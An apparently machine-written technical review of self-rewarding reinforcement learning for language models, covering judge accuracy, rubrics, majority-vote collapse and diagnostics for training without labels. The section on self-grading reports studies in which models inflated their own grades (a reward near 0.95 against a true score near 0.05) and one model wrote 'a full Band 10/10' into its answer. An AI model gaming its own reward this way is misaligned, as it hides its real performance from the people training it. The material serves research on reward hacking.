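$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

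where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely.

The table shows average accuracy for Llama-3 on five benchmarks, four of multiple-choice questions and one of mathematics problems.

| Method | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grades | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
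| Probability scores | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Probability scores with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks with the consistency check, but without it, accuracy fell on four of them in the second round. Written grades left the model worse than it started on everything except mathematics. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so the results do not settle which method is better for essays or advice, but they suggest that a model able to follow grading instructions cannot necessarily grade itself usefully.

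Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, used consistency to train a separate judge, which could then grade the answers of another model. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. A verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second, and the pseudo-label is

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}(\text{average current verdict} + \text{average past pseudo-label})$$

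Suppose a verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1. If five of eight current verdicts favour the first answer, their average is −0.25. If the last four pseudo-labels for this pair were +1, +1, −1 and +1, their average is +0.5. The two averages sum to +0.25, so the second answer becomes the pseudo-label even though it lost the current vote. Each verdict that agrees with the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and each that disagrees gets −1. A verdict on the winning side can get an extra 0.1 if its critique is close in meaning to the others. The past average keeps one odd group of verdicts from reversing the training, but it also makes an early mistake harder to correct.

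This training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9 to 73.5 percent on five tests of how well a judge predicts preferences. Reinforcement learning with true labels reached 72.5 percent, and a simple majority vote reached 71.7 percent. These tests don't show whether a policy trained by such a judge writes better answers, because optimisation can expose weaknesses that a fixed test does not.

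Random variation in the grades is another source of error, so Yuan and colleagues average three gradings and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averages eleven. When the reward depends on the whole group of rollouts, the composition of the group adds more variation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, placed a correct rollout and an incorrect one each in 100 random groups of sixteen. Under four self-rewarding methods, including the majority vote, a rollout's advantage often changed sign from group to group. With an answer key, the advantage varied in size but kept the same sign.

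Their remedy is to draw some extra rollouts and compute each rollout's reward across many of the possible groups. Suppose a group has three rollouts and the pool has seven, of which four end in 12 and three in 15. A rollout ending in 12 would be in the majority in 80 percent of its possible groups, and one ending in 15 in 60 percent. The method computes the expected advantage from these frequencies instead of from a single random group. This makes training steadier, but it still favours 12 even if 15 is correct. The method also relies on answers that a program can match, so essays would need a different reward, such as a grade relative to the other rollouts.

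### Four uses of human feedback

People can contribute before training by grading or ranking a few answers, as in the first step of the self-rewarding loop. This takes little human work because a judge trained on 1,630 gradings can grade any number of new answers. But the human feedback stays fixed while the policy's answers keep changing.

A model can also expand a small set of human preferences into a larger one. In Spread Preference Annotation, a model learns from a few human-labelled pairs and then labels new pairs itself. DPO makes this possible without written grades, because the probability score above can rank answers that no person has seen. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of one answer by 12 and of another by 4, their scores are 1.2 and 0.4. Under DPO's preference model, the first answer then has a 69 percent chance of being the better one. Pairs with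 a chance close to 50 percent are good candidates for human review or removal. The model may also spread any peculiarity of the small set, such as a few annotators' preference for bullet points.

Rubrics put human judgement into the grading instructions. Instead of asking how good an answer is, a rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, combine these decisions as

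$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of the criterion, which is negative for things the answer should avoid.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 4 for suggesting a drug that is unsafe for the patient. An answer that advises emergency care but suggests the drug earns 5 − 4 = 1 out of a possible 8 points, a reward of 0.125. If the judge overlooks the drug, the reward rises to 0.625. Such a mistake is easier to find afterwards when the judge grades each criterion than when it gives a single grade out of 5. However, writing the criteria takes expert time, and a rubric gives no credit for strengths its writers did not think of.

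Finally, people can audit the grades during training. Yuan and colleagues checked their judge after each iteration, but always on the same rankings of answers from Open Assistant. During training, the judge grades the policy's own answers, which may have different faults. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes a second test on answers from the starting model, but uses GPT-4 as the reference because there were no human rankings for them. In a better audit, people would rank fresh answers from the current policy without seeing the grades, and their rankings would be compared with the judge's for each prompt. The audit becomes part of the training method if the trainer uses the results to correct the judge, change the rubric or reduce the weight of the grades.

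Small audits can miss grading errors. Plesner and colleagues asked two experts to review 50 criteria that Claude Opus 4.6 had graded, and neither found a mistake. Even if the 50 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent.

### How accurate a rubric judge has to be

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using different judges to apply the rubrics. They also trained the largest model on legal and financial questions. They screened 52 judges and chose twelve to use in training, although some of the training runs did not finish. Three stronger models then scored the trained policies and served as the reference for the judges' accuracy.

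The measure of accuracy is F1. It combines the share of the judge's "criterion met" decisions that are right with the share of the criteria actually met that the judge finds. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference. The results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard medical questions show why no minimum score can guarantee success:

| Judge | F1 | Policy's score after training |
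|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | About 0.76 | Below the untrained policy |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but above the untrained policy |

Two judges with nearly the same F1 led to opposite results, and the one that failed, Qwen3 8B, was the same model as the policy. That fits the concern that a policy and its judge share weaknesses, but one case is not enough to rule out some other fault in Qwen3 8B as a judge, and Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did more damage to a smaller policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that ended well below its starting score.

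Agreement was still somewhat informative, particularly about very poor judges, but it did not rank the better ones correctly. On the mixed set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT-OSS-20B had the higher F1.

One reason is that F1 counts all mistakes the same, while GRPO responds only to differences within a group. If a judge wrongly credits every rollout with asking about the duration of the pain, all the rewards rise by the same amount and the advantages do not change. If another judge wrongly gives that credit only to rollouts that open with a polite phrase, the policy learns to open with the phrase. The second judge may do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes. F1 also counts a mistake on a 5-point criterion the same as one on a 1-point criterion, although the first matters more.

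A trainer should therefore use accuracy to rule out bad judges and then compare the remaining ones in short training runs, with a trusted test at the end. Grading need not be expensive. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Gemma's price per token is lower. Across all domains, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95 percent of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing those results, so it may do less well on a new task. They did not train with Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unclear how much a more expensive judge would have helped.

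### Self-grading without an outside reference

If a policy can change the grade, it can raise its reward without improving the answer. Doing so is a form of wireheading, which means interfering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and ignored natural rewards such as food.

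Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first give a short proof that such interference increases reward. Suppose a policy can always give itself a reward of 1, while honest work averages at most 0.8. Giving itself 1 then yields at least 0.2 more per step, on average, than honest work, whatever the quality of the work. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the open question is whether a real model finds this strategy during training.

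To test it, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: one-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the reward was the true score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. Since the last two conditions used the same prompts, any difference between them must come from using the grade as the reward.

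On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon received a reward of about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, the true score was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the true score by 0.92 on summaries and by 0.20 on film reviews. When grades no longer affected the reward, the gap fell to 0.55 on summaries and disappeared on the other two tasks. The Mistral model also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered 75 percent of the problems correctly, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

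The gap of 0.55 is hard to interpret because the true score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, and even a good summary can score far below 1. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from comparing two different scales. This doesn't affect the fall in the true score from 0.20 to 0.05, since both values are ROUGE scores.

The experiment gave the model a more direct incentive to give high grades than most self-rewarding methods do, because the update trained it on the text of the grade as well as the answer. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, DPO trains only on the answers, so the model gets no direct benefit from giving a higher grade. A trainer who uses GRPO can remove the direct incentive by leaving the grade's tokens out of the update or by using a frozen copy of the model to grade.

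Leaving the grade out removes the most direct incentive, but the policy can still learn to write answers that get high grades. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps with no outside reference. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, including its welfare, its character and the risks of AI, and some were moral dilemmas. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. It was then asked what reward from 0 to 9 it would give each answer, with no criteria suggested, and that number became the answer's reward. The grading reply itself was rewarded only for containing a valid number.

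Zhong ran the experiment 60 times with different random seeds. In half the runs the model got a plain grading question, and in the other half it was told that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. In this small experiment, all the runs diverged to some degree, even though they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, one spoke as a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, while trained versions gave various names, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. In at least one run, the model gamed the grade by writing "a full Band 10/10" in its own answer.

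The way GRPO scales rewards probably contributed. If fifteen answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the 9 receives an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct answer among fifteen wrong ones. When the grader has no criteria, the extra point may be due to chance, but the update still makes similar answers more likely, and the same model then grades the next batch. Small chance differences early in a run can therefore grow into a settled style.

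Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. A larger model, ordinary tasks or a detailed rubric might have given much more uniform results. The claims of feelings are also hard to assess because many of the trained models answered "Yes" to any question.

A change in a model's character could affect its grading as well as its answers. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, though they favoured stories from their own character only slightly. When the judge and the policy are the same model, a drift in character can therefore change the grading standard during training. Regrading a fixed set of answers at intervals would reveal this, since any change in their grades must come from the judge.

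### When checking is easier than solving

Self-grading is better justified when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 8 and 25 can make 67 as 25 × 3 − 8. With four numbers, there are 7,680 ways to order them, choose the operations and place the brackets, although many are equivalent, while checking a proposed solution takes three operations.

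The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it to judge whether the solution was correct and used its yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Separate runs used a confidence reward or the true result instead. Both models were more accurate with self-checking than with the confidence reward.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit its own checker. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. This is encouraging, but the recovery happened in one type of puzzle, and a trainer without the true results could not have known whether to wait or stop.

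The ability to follow instructions made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, started above 60 percent accuracy and rose to more than 80 percent with either of two checking prompts. The base version improved with only one of them. A trainer should therefore test several prompt wordings on answers known to be right or wrong before using the model's verdicts as rewards.

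He et al. group self-checking with outside rewards, arguing that a procedure for checking arithmetic does not get worse as the policy changes. That is true of a calculator, but their checker was the policy itself, and its accuracy changed during training. A few lines of code can compute the true result in Countdown, which makes it useful for experiments but also makes a self-reward unnecessary for training on it.

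Checking an answer has an advantage over producing one when the prompt and the answer contain everything the checker needs and the check is simpler than the search for a solution. For example, a model can check a proposed root of an equation by substituting it back in. Checking the number of ways to tile a board usually offers no such advantage, because it means counting them again. A model that does not know the answer to a factual question can seldom recognise it without looking it up. Open-ended tasks often combine parts the model can check with parts it cannot. It can check whether a travel plan stays within budget, but not whether the traveller will enjoy it. A rubric can separate these parts, so that the policy grades those it can check and people grade a sample of the rest.

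Another approach is to place an open-ended task inside a game that has a definite result. *SpyRL Qwen3 4B Writing* describes a model trained this way on creative writing, without human labels or a judge of quality. Several copies of the model write from the same prompt, but one of them, the spy, sees only part of it. The copies then vote on which one is the spy, and the program can check their votes against the right answer. The spy can escape suspicion by writing as well as the copies that saw the whole prompt, or by writing something that resembles their stories. The game may therefore reward conventional writing along with good writing, and human readers would have to judge how much of each it produces.

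## Testing whether the model's self-assessment is reliable enough to train on

A self-reward is useful only if the answers it favours are usually correct. A trainer can check this before training on a small set of problems with known answers, but how accurate the self-reward must be depends on how much harm a wrong reward does. In experiments by He and colleagues that trained on single problems, the policy usually became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studied whole batches of problems and found that the errors on different problems largely cancelled out.

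### Why the most common answer takes over

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer, and $p_0$ that probability before an update. Under the majority-vote reward, the average reward is simply $p$. He and colleagues analyse an update that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. Rollouts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the update only has to choose $p$, and it maximises

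$$p - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts ended in 12. If the policy's true probability of answering 12 is 0.625 and $\beta$ is 1, three full updates raise it to 0.819, then 0.925, then 0.971. These figures are the same whether 12 is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. If 15 is correct and starts at 0.25, its probability falls to 0.12, then 0.05, then 0.02.

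Under the theorem, $p$ converges to 1 as the updates continue, provided that the same answer remains the majority throughout and every update makes at least some minimum progress. In real training, each gradient step covers only part of the distance, which slows convergence but doesn't change the limit.

The proof also assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the policy at the start of each update. If it were measured from the original model instead, every update in the example would have the same target probability, 0.819, and the probability would stop there. This protection is negligible at the penalty strengths used in practice. He et al. tried a $\beta$ of 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

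The researchers checked the theorem by training on each of four MATH-500 problems alone, with 1,024 rollouts per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem accounted for only 6.6 to 15.1 percent of rollouts. After 50 steps, the same answers accounted for 98.5 to 99.8 percent, so a narrow lead over many scattered answers was enough for them to dominate. The researchers also collected votes once for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates without voting again. The reward based on those votes reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

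He et al. only outline a similar argument for confidence rewards that always score a likelier answer higher. Self-certainty can give a likelier rollout a lower score, but it also pushes the policy toward more concentrated predictions.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, with 100 passes per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the rollout. They tracked the policy's greedy answer, found by choosing the most probable token at every step.

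Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the policy became more certain of its answer, but whether that answer was correct did not change. The result depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. On the two problems that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first, so the self-reward can be right even when the greedy answer is wrong.

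The researchers then chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. Training on any one of them led the policy to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Those two had also improved in the first test, so the policy was probably already close to solving them. The theorem still cannot explain the improvement, because it treats each problem separately.

### Why errors on different problems can cancel out

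Every problem in a batch changes the same parameters, so a policy's answer to one problem also depends on the rewards for all the others. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a problem's output came from that problem's own gradient. The share was 0.09 to 0.38 percent for two Qwen3 models in batches of 64 to 128 problems, and 0.83 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a batch of 64. In batches of eight, it was 3 to 30 percent. He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, so the share was necessarily 100 percent.

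A wrong vote therefore has little direct influence on its own problem in a large batch. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. They estimated from the gradients that the update would still make a correct answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

What matters then is how the errors add up. Each wrong vote pushes the parameters in some direction that the answer key would not have chosen. If these directions are unrelated, the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of errors, like the distance covered by a random walk. Correct rewards push partly in a common direction, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of problems. Wilson and colleagues express the comparison as

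$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $R$ is the size of the sideways error relative to the answer-key update, $B$ is the number of problems, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. The typical lengths of the individual errors and the answer-key gradients are $s_e$ and $s_g$. Their average alignments are $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

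A larger batch reduces the effect of unrelated errors but does little about errors that share a direction. For illustration, let 30 percent of the votes be wrong, the typical lengths be equal and $\rho_g$ be 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, increasing the batch from 256 problems to 2,560 lowers $R$ from 0.22 to 0.08. If the errors have an alignment of 0.04, the same increase lowers $R$ only from 0.45 to 0.43.

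On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the answer-key gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on the rest. For the voting errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

### Comparing votes with the answer key on five models

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether votes and answer keys produce the same update. For every rollout, they stored a compressed copy of the gradient that would make that rollout more likely. This let them calculate the update under any reward from the same set of rollouts.

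Even two answer-key updates differ if they come from different problems, so the researchers used that difference as their benchmark. They split the problems in half and calculated the cosine between the answer-key updates from the two halves, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They then replaced one of the two updates with a majority-vote update.

| Model | Two answer-key updates | Vote and answer key |
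|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The low values for the Llama models mostly reflect the limited number of problems. To correct for this, the researchers divided the cosine between vote and answer key by $\sqrt{YZ}$, where $Y$ is the cosine between two answer-key updates and $Z$ the cosine between two vote updates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $Z$ was 0.36, so the corrected value is 0.40 divided by $\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.36}$, or about 1. The corrected values were close to 1 for all five models. The vote and answer-key updates could still differ somewhat in direction, since the confidence interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct extends down to 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

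The comparison also leaves out problems on which the answer key gives every rollout the same reward, because they contribute nothing to the answer-key update. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 problems, including any that no rollout solved, where a vote can only reward a wrong answer. Including the 92 problems hardly changed the estimated direction, but it raised the sideways error from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the answer-key update. The hardest problems therefore add a lot of noise, though not in a consistent direction.

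To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the answer-key rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct rollouts wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine between each version's update and the true answer-key update. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

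| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping rewards weakens the update but doesn't change its direction. With 30 percent flipped, a correct rollout has an average reward of 0.7 and an incorrect one 0.3, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4 but keeps its sign. The length rule introduces the same bias on every problem, and at 30 percent the update points slightly away from the one the correct rewards would give.

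Full training runs also tolerate considerable noise, though how much depends on the task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), corrupting up to 30 percent of the labels did little harm in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent on mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama models performed worse on graph problems at 50 percent. A model's own errors may do more damage than random ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses wrong answers written by a model as its main source of noise, and notes that real labelling errors are often systematic.

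### Why similar updates can still lead to different models

The gradient comparison describes single updates, but small differences can accumulate over a run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with votes and once with the answer key. Each step used 256 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. After 20 steps, the vote update on a batch was still within 14 degrees of the answer-key update.

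Training on votes raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2-point gain from training on the answer key. The gap was larger for the accuracy of a 64-rollout majority vote, which rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with votes and to 84.5 percent with the answer key. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more often, while training on the answer key also did more to change which answer was most common.

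Training on majority votes corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps. Only 3 of the other 68 changed from right to wrong.

Part of the gap may come from errors that persist from step to step. Errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for answer-key updates but above the 0.001 for a random reward. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues do not fully explain the gap, and their training runs cover one model and only 26 steps.

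The votes also had to come from the current policy. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the rollouts with the original model's majority answers, which were right on 33 percent of problems, compared with 35 percent for the current policy's. The original model's labels delivered 63 percent of the useful part of the answer-key update, and the current policy's labels delivered 98 percent.

### What each account explains

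The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that a problem's majority answer never changes. They verified this by training on problems one at a time, but in a mixed batch, updates from other problems can change the majority answer. The theorem best describes training in which the updates affecting a problem come mostly from its own votes, as with single problems, very small batches or many passes over the same questions. Wilson and colleagues' account better explains the early gains from large, varied batches, including how a policy trained with TTRL can become more accurate than its first votes. Neither account predicts when the gains will stop.

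Repeated training on a small benchmark lies between these two cases. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on them with majority votes. The models already solved 44.5 percent of the problems reliably, learned to solve only another 0.7 percent, and became less accurate on 21.6 percent.

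The damage depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, although its overall score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Qwen3-4B became less accurate on only 0.8 percent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the large share of problems it already answered reliably. An average score can therefore rise while the model gets worse on many problems, which is a reason to keep results for each problem in any test of a self-reward.

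### Checking a labelled sample

A practical test starts by collecting correct answers to a random sample of the training problems. Including only problems that are easy to label would probably make the self-reward seem more reliable than it is. The policy should answer the sampled problems with the same prompt, temperature and number of rollouts as in the planned training. These problems should stay out of the final test set.

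The trainer then groups the problems by how strongly the rollouts agree and measures the accuracy of the votes in each group. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Share of rollouts giving the majority answer | Problems | Correct votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 50% to under 80% | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| Under 50% | 70 | 21 | 30% |

In this example, the vote is right on 62 percent of all the problems, but on 79 percent of those where at least half the rollouts agree. A trainer could use the votes as rewards on those problems and find another source of rewards for the rest. If accuracy were about the same in every row, agreement would not help the trainer decide which votes to trust.

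The six confident errors in the top row deserve the most attention. They look the same as the 54 correct votes until someone checks the answers, and Wang and colleagues showed that taking more rollouts does not correct them. The labelled sample gives an estimate of how common they are. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for overall accuracy and about 8 for accuracy on the 60 problems in the top row.

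Confidence rewards should be tested within each problem, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. Scores can be higher on easy problems than on hard ones without being higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same problem. For each problem with both correct and incorrect rollouts, the trainer should measure how often a correct rollout scores higher than an incorrect one. A result near 50 percent means the score is no better than chance at telling them apart.

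The overall share of correct rewards can also mislead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates rewards given to wrong answers from rewards withheld from correct ones, and combines the two error rates into a single number:

$$J = \text{share of correct rollouts rewarded} - \text{share of incorrect rollouts rewarded}$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect scorer and averages 0 for random rewards. In the earlier example with 64 rollouts, the vote gave 81 percent of them the right reward. But it rewarded 10 of the 62 incorrect rollouts and neither of the two correct ones, so wrong answers were more likely to be rewarded and $J$ is −0.16.

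### Looking for errors with a common pattern

Next, the trainer can sort the wrong majority answers by topic, length and type of mistake to see whether the errors have something in common. Twenty unrelated arithmetic slips are less worrying than twenty answers that all leave out a unit conversion, since training would reinforce the same omission each time. Wilson and colleagues expect self-rewards to fail where errors are shared, for example in fields with widespread misconceptions.

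Length is easy to check and often matters. If incorrect rollouts with high scores are consistently shorter than correct ones with low scores, the reward partly favors brevity. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wilson and colleagues found a corrected cosine of only 0.54 between the self-certainty update and the answer-key update. Controlling for length raised it to 0.96, but on the two Llama models it lowered the cosine from 0.86 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.76. Training on votes is therefore not interchangeable with training on confidence, even when both have similar accuracy on a sample.

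A team that can store gradients could run Wilson and colleagues' comparison on its own labelled problems. Wilson and colleagues used 151 to 636 problems per model, so a few dozen would probably be too few. Reading the errors takes less work and may reveal a pattern with an easily fixed cause, such as an ambiguous instruction about units.

### A short trial and the Model Collapse Step

Testing the self-reward on a labelled sample shows how reliable it is before training, but the self-reward changes with the policy. He et al. therefore propose a short trial that trains a copy of the model on majority-vote rewards. They record the Model Collapse Step, the first step at which fewer than 1 percent of the individual majority-vote rewards match those from the answer key. A model that collapses later should have better initial knowledge for reinforcement learning.

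The measure was tested on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For comparison, each model was trained with correct answers on about 17,000 problems, and its improvement was measured on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from this training. The timing of collapse predicted the gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's pass@256 and pass@1.

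To reduce the computation needed for the trial, the researchers updated the policy after every problem, which speeds up collapse. The seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These 662 steps used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, while the estimate for full training is 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. Both estimates assume that every answer reaches the length limit.

The collapse steps fall into two groups, one at 22 or below and one at 112 or above. With only seven models, this is better evidence that the trial can separate weak candidates from strong ones than that it can rank similar models. The validation also covers only mathematics and predicts improvement from training with an answer key. It does not directly test how much a model would gain from self-reward or combined rewards.

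The measure compares the vote's rewards with the answer key's, so it requires correct answers for at least some of the problems, although He and colleagues list it as requiring none. The training itself doesn't need them. The labelled sample can provide these answers if the trial includes the sample's problems.

The 1 percent threshold is also reached very late, when the policy already gives the same wrong answer in nearly every rollout for almost every problem. A trainer should therefore also record the step at which accuracy on the labelled sample peaks. That step is a guide to the real run only if the trial used the same settings, and the fast settings are better suited to comparing models.

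Some warning signs can be measured without labels. Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It tended to rise early in training and then drop before accuracy visibly fell. On MATH-500, 41.1 percent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rollouts were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3 percent were correct after it had dropped. However, the flip rate also falls when the policy settles on correct answers, so we can't tell from a drop alone whether the policy has settled on right or wrong ones. A drop is still a good time to check the labelled problems again.

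### How the results change for code

A self-reward that passes these checks on mathematics can still fail in another field. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and compared rewards from running test cases with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. It did not test voting, which is hard to apply to programs.

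At first the confidence rewards worked about as well as the test cases. Training with the token entropy reward reached 16.6 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, while training with test cases reached 15.4 percent after 100. But accuracy then stalled or fell with all four confidence rewards, and with the self-certainty reward it was down to 9.3 percent after 200 steps.

With the confidence rewards, the average answer also fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Training with test cases kept it at about 5,300. A preference for short answers is an error that does not cancel out across problems, because it pushes in a similar direction on each one. In some longer runs, the answers instead grew until they reached the length limit.

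Jin and colleagues also examined whether confidence still identified correct programs after training. At step 105, the model trained on self-certainty had become more confident in both its correct and its incorrect programs, and its confidence scores separated the two less well than those of the model trained with test cases. The results of a confidence check made before training can therefore stop being accurate after about a hundred steps.

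A short period of self-reward did little lasting harm. When the researchers switched to test cases after 50 steps of self-certainty training, the model reached 15.1 percent, close to the 15.4 percent from using test cases throughout. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0 percent. Self-reward might therefore reduce the need for test cases early in training, but it did not produce a better final model in these experiments.

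The results also varied between models. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5 from a later set of experiments, in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a higher length limit.

| Model | Test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |

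For the smallest model, a random reward did better than any of the confidence rewards. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the random reward came close to the best confidence reward, although the random reward's score comes from a test that allowed longer answers. On these two models, training with confidence rewards achieved little or nothing more than training with random rewards.

Qwen3-4B is the exception. Training it on self-certainty beat training it on test cases by almost 7 percentage points, and self-certainty kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On version 6 of the benchmark, which contains newer problems, the two were nearly tied at 26.3 and 26.5 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can learn from confidence without severe collapse. Size alone cannot explain the result, since the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit in the same way. Qwen3-4B had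 no random-reward run, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the self-certainty scores. Adding a random-reward run to the short trial would help a trainer answer that question before committing to a full run.

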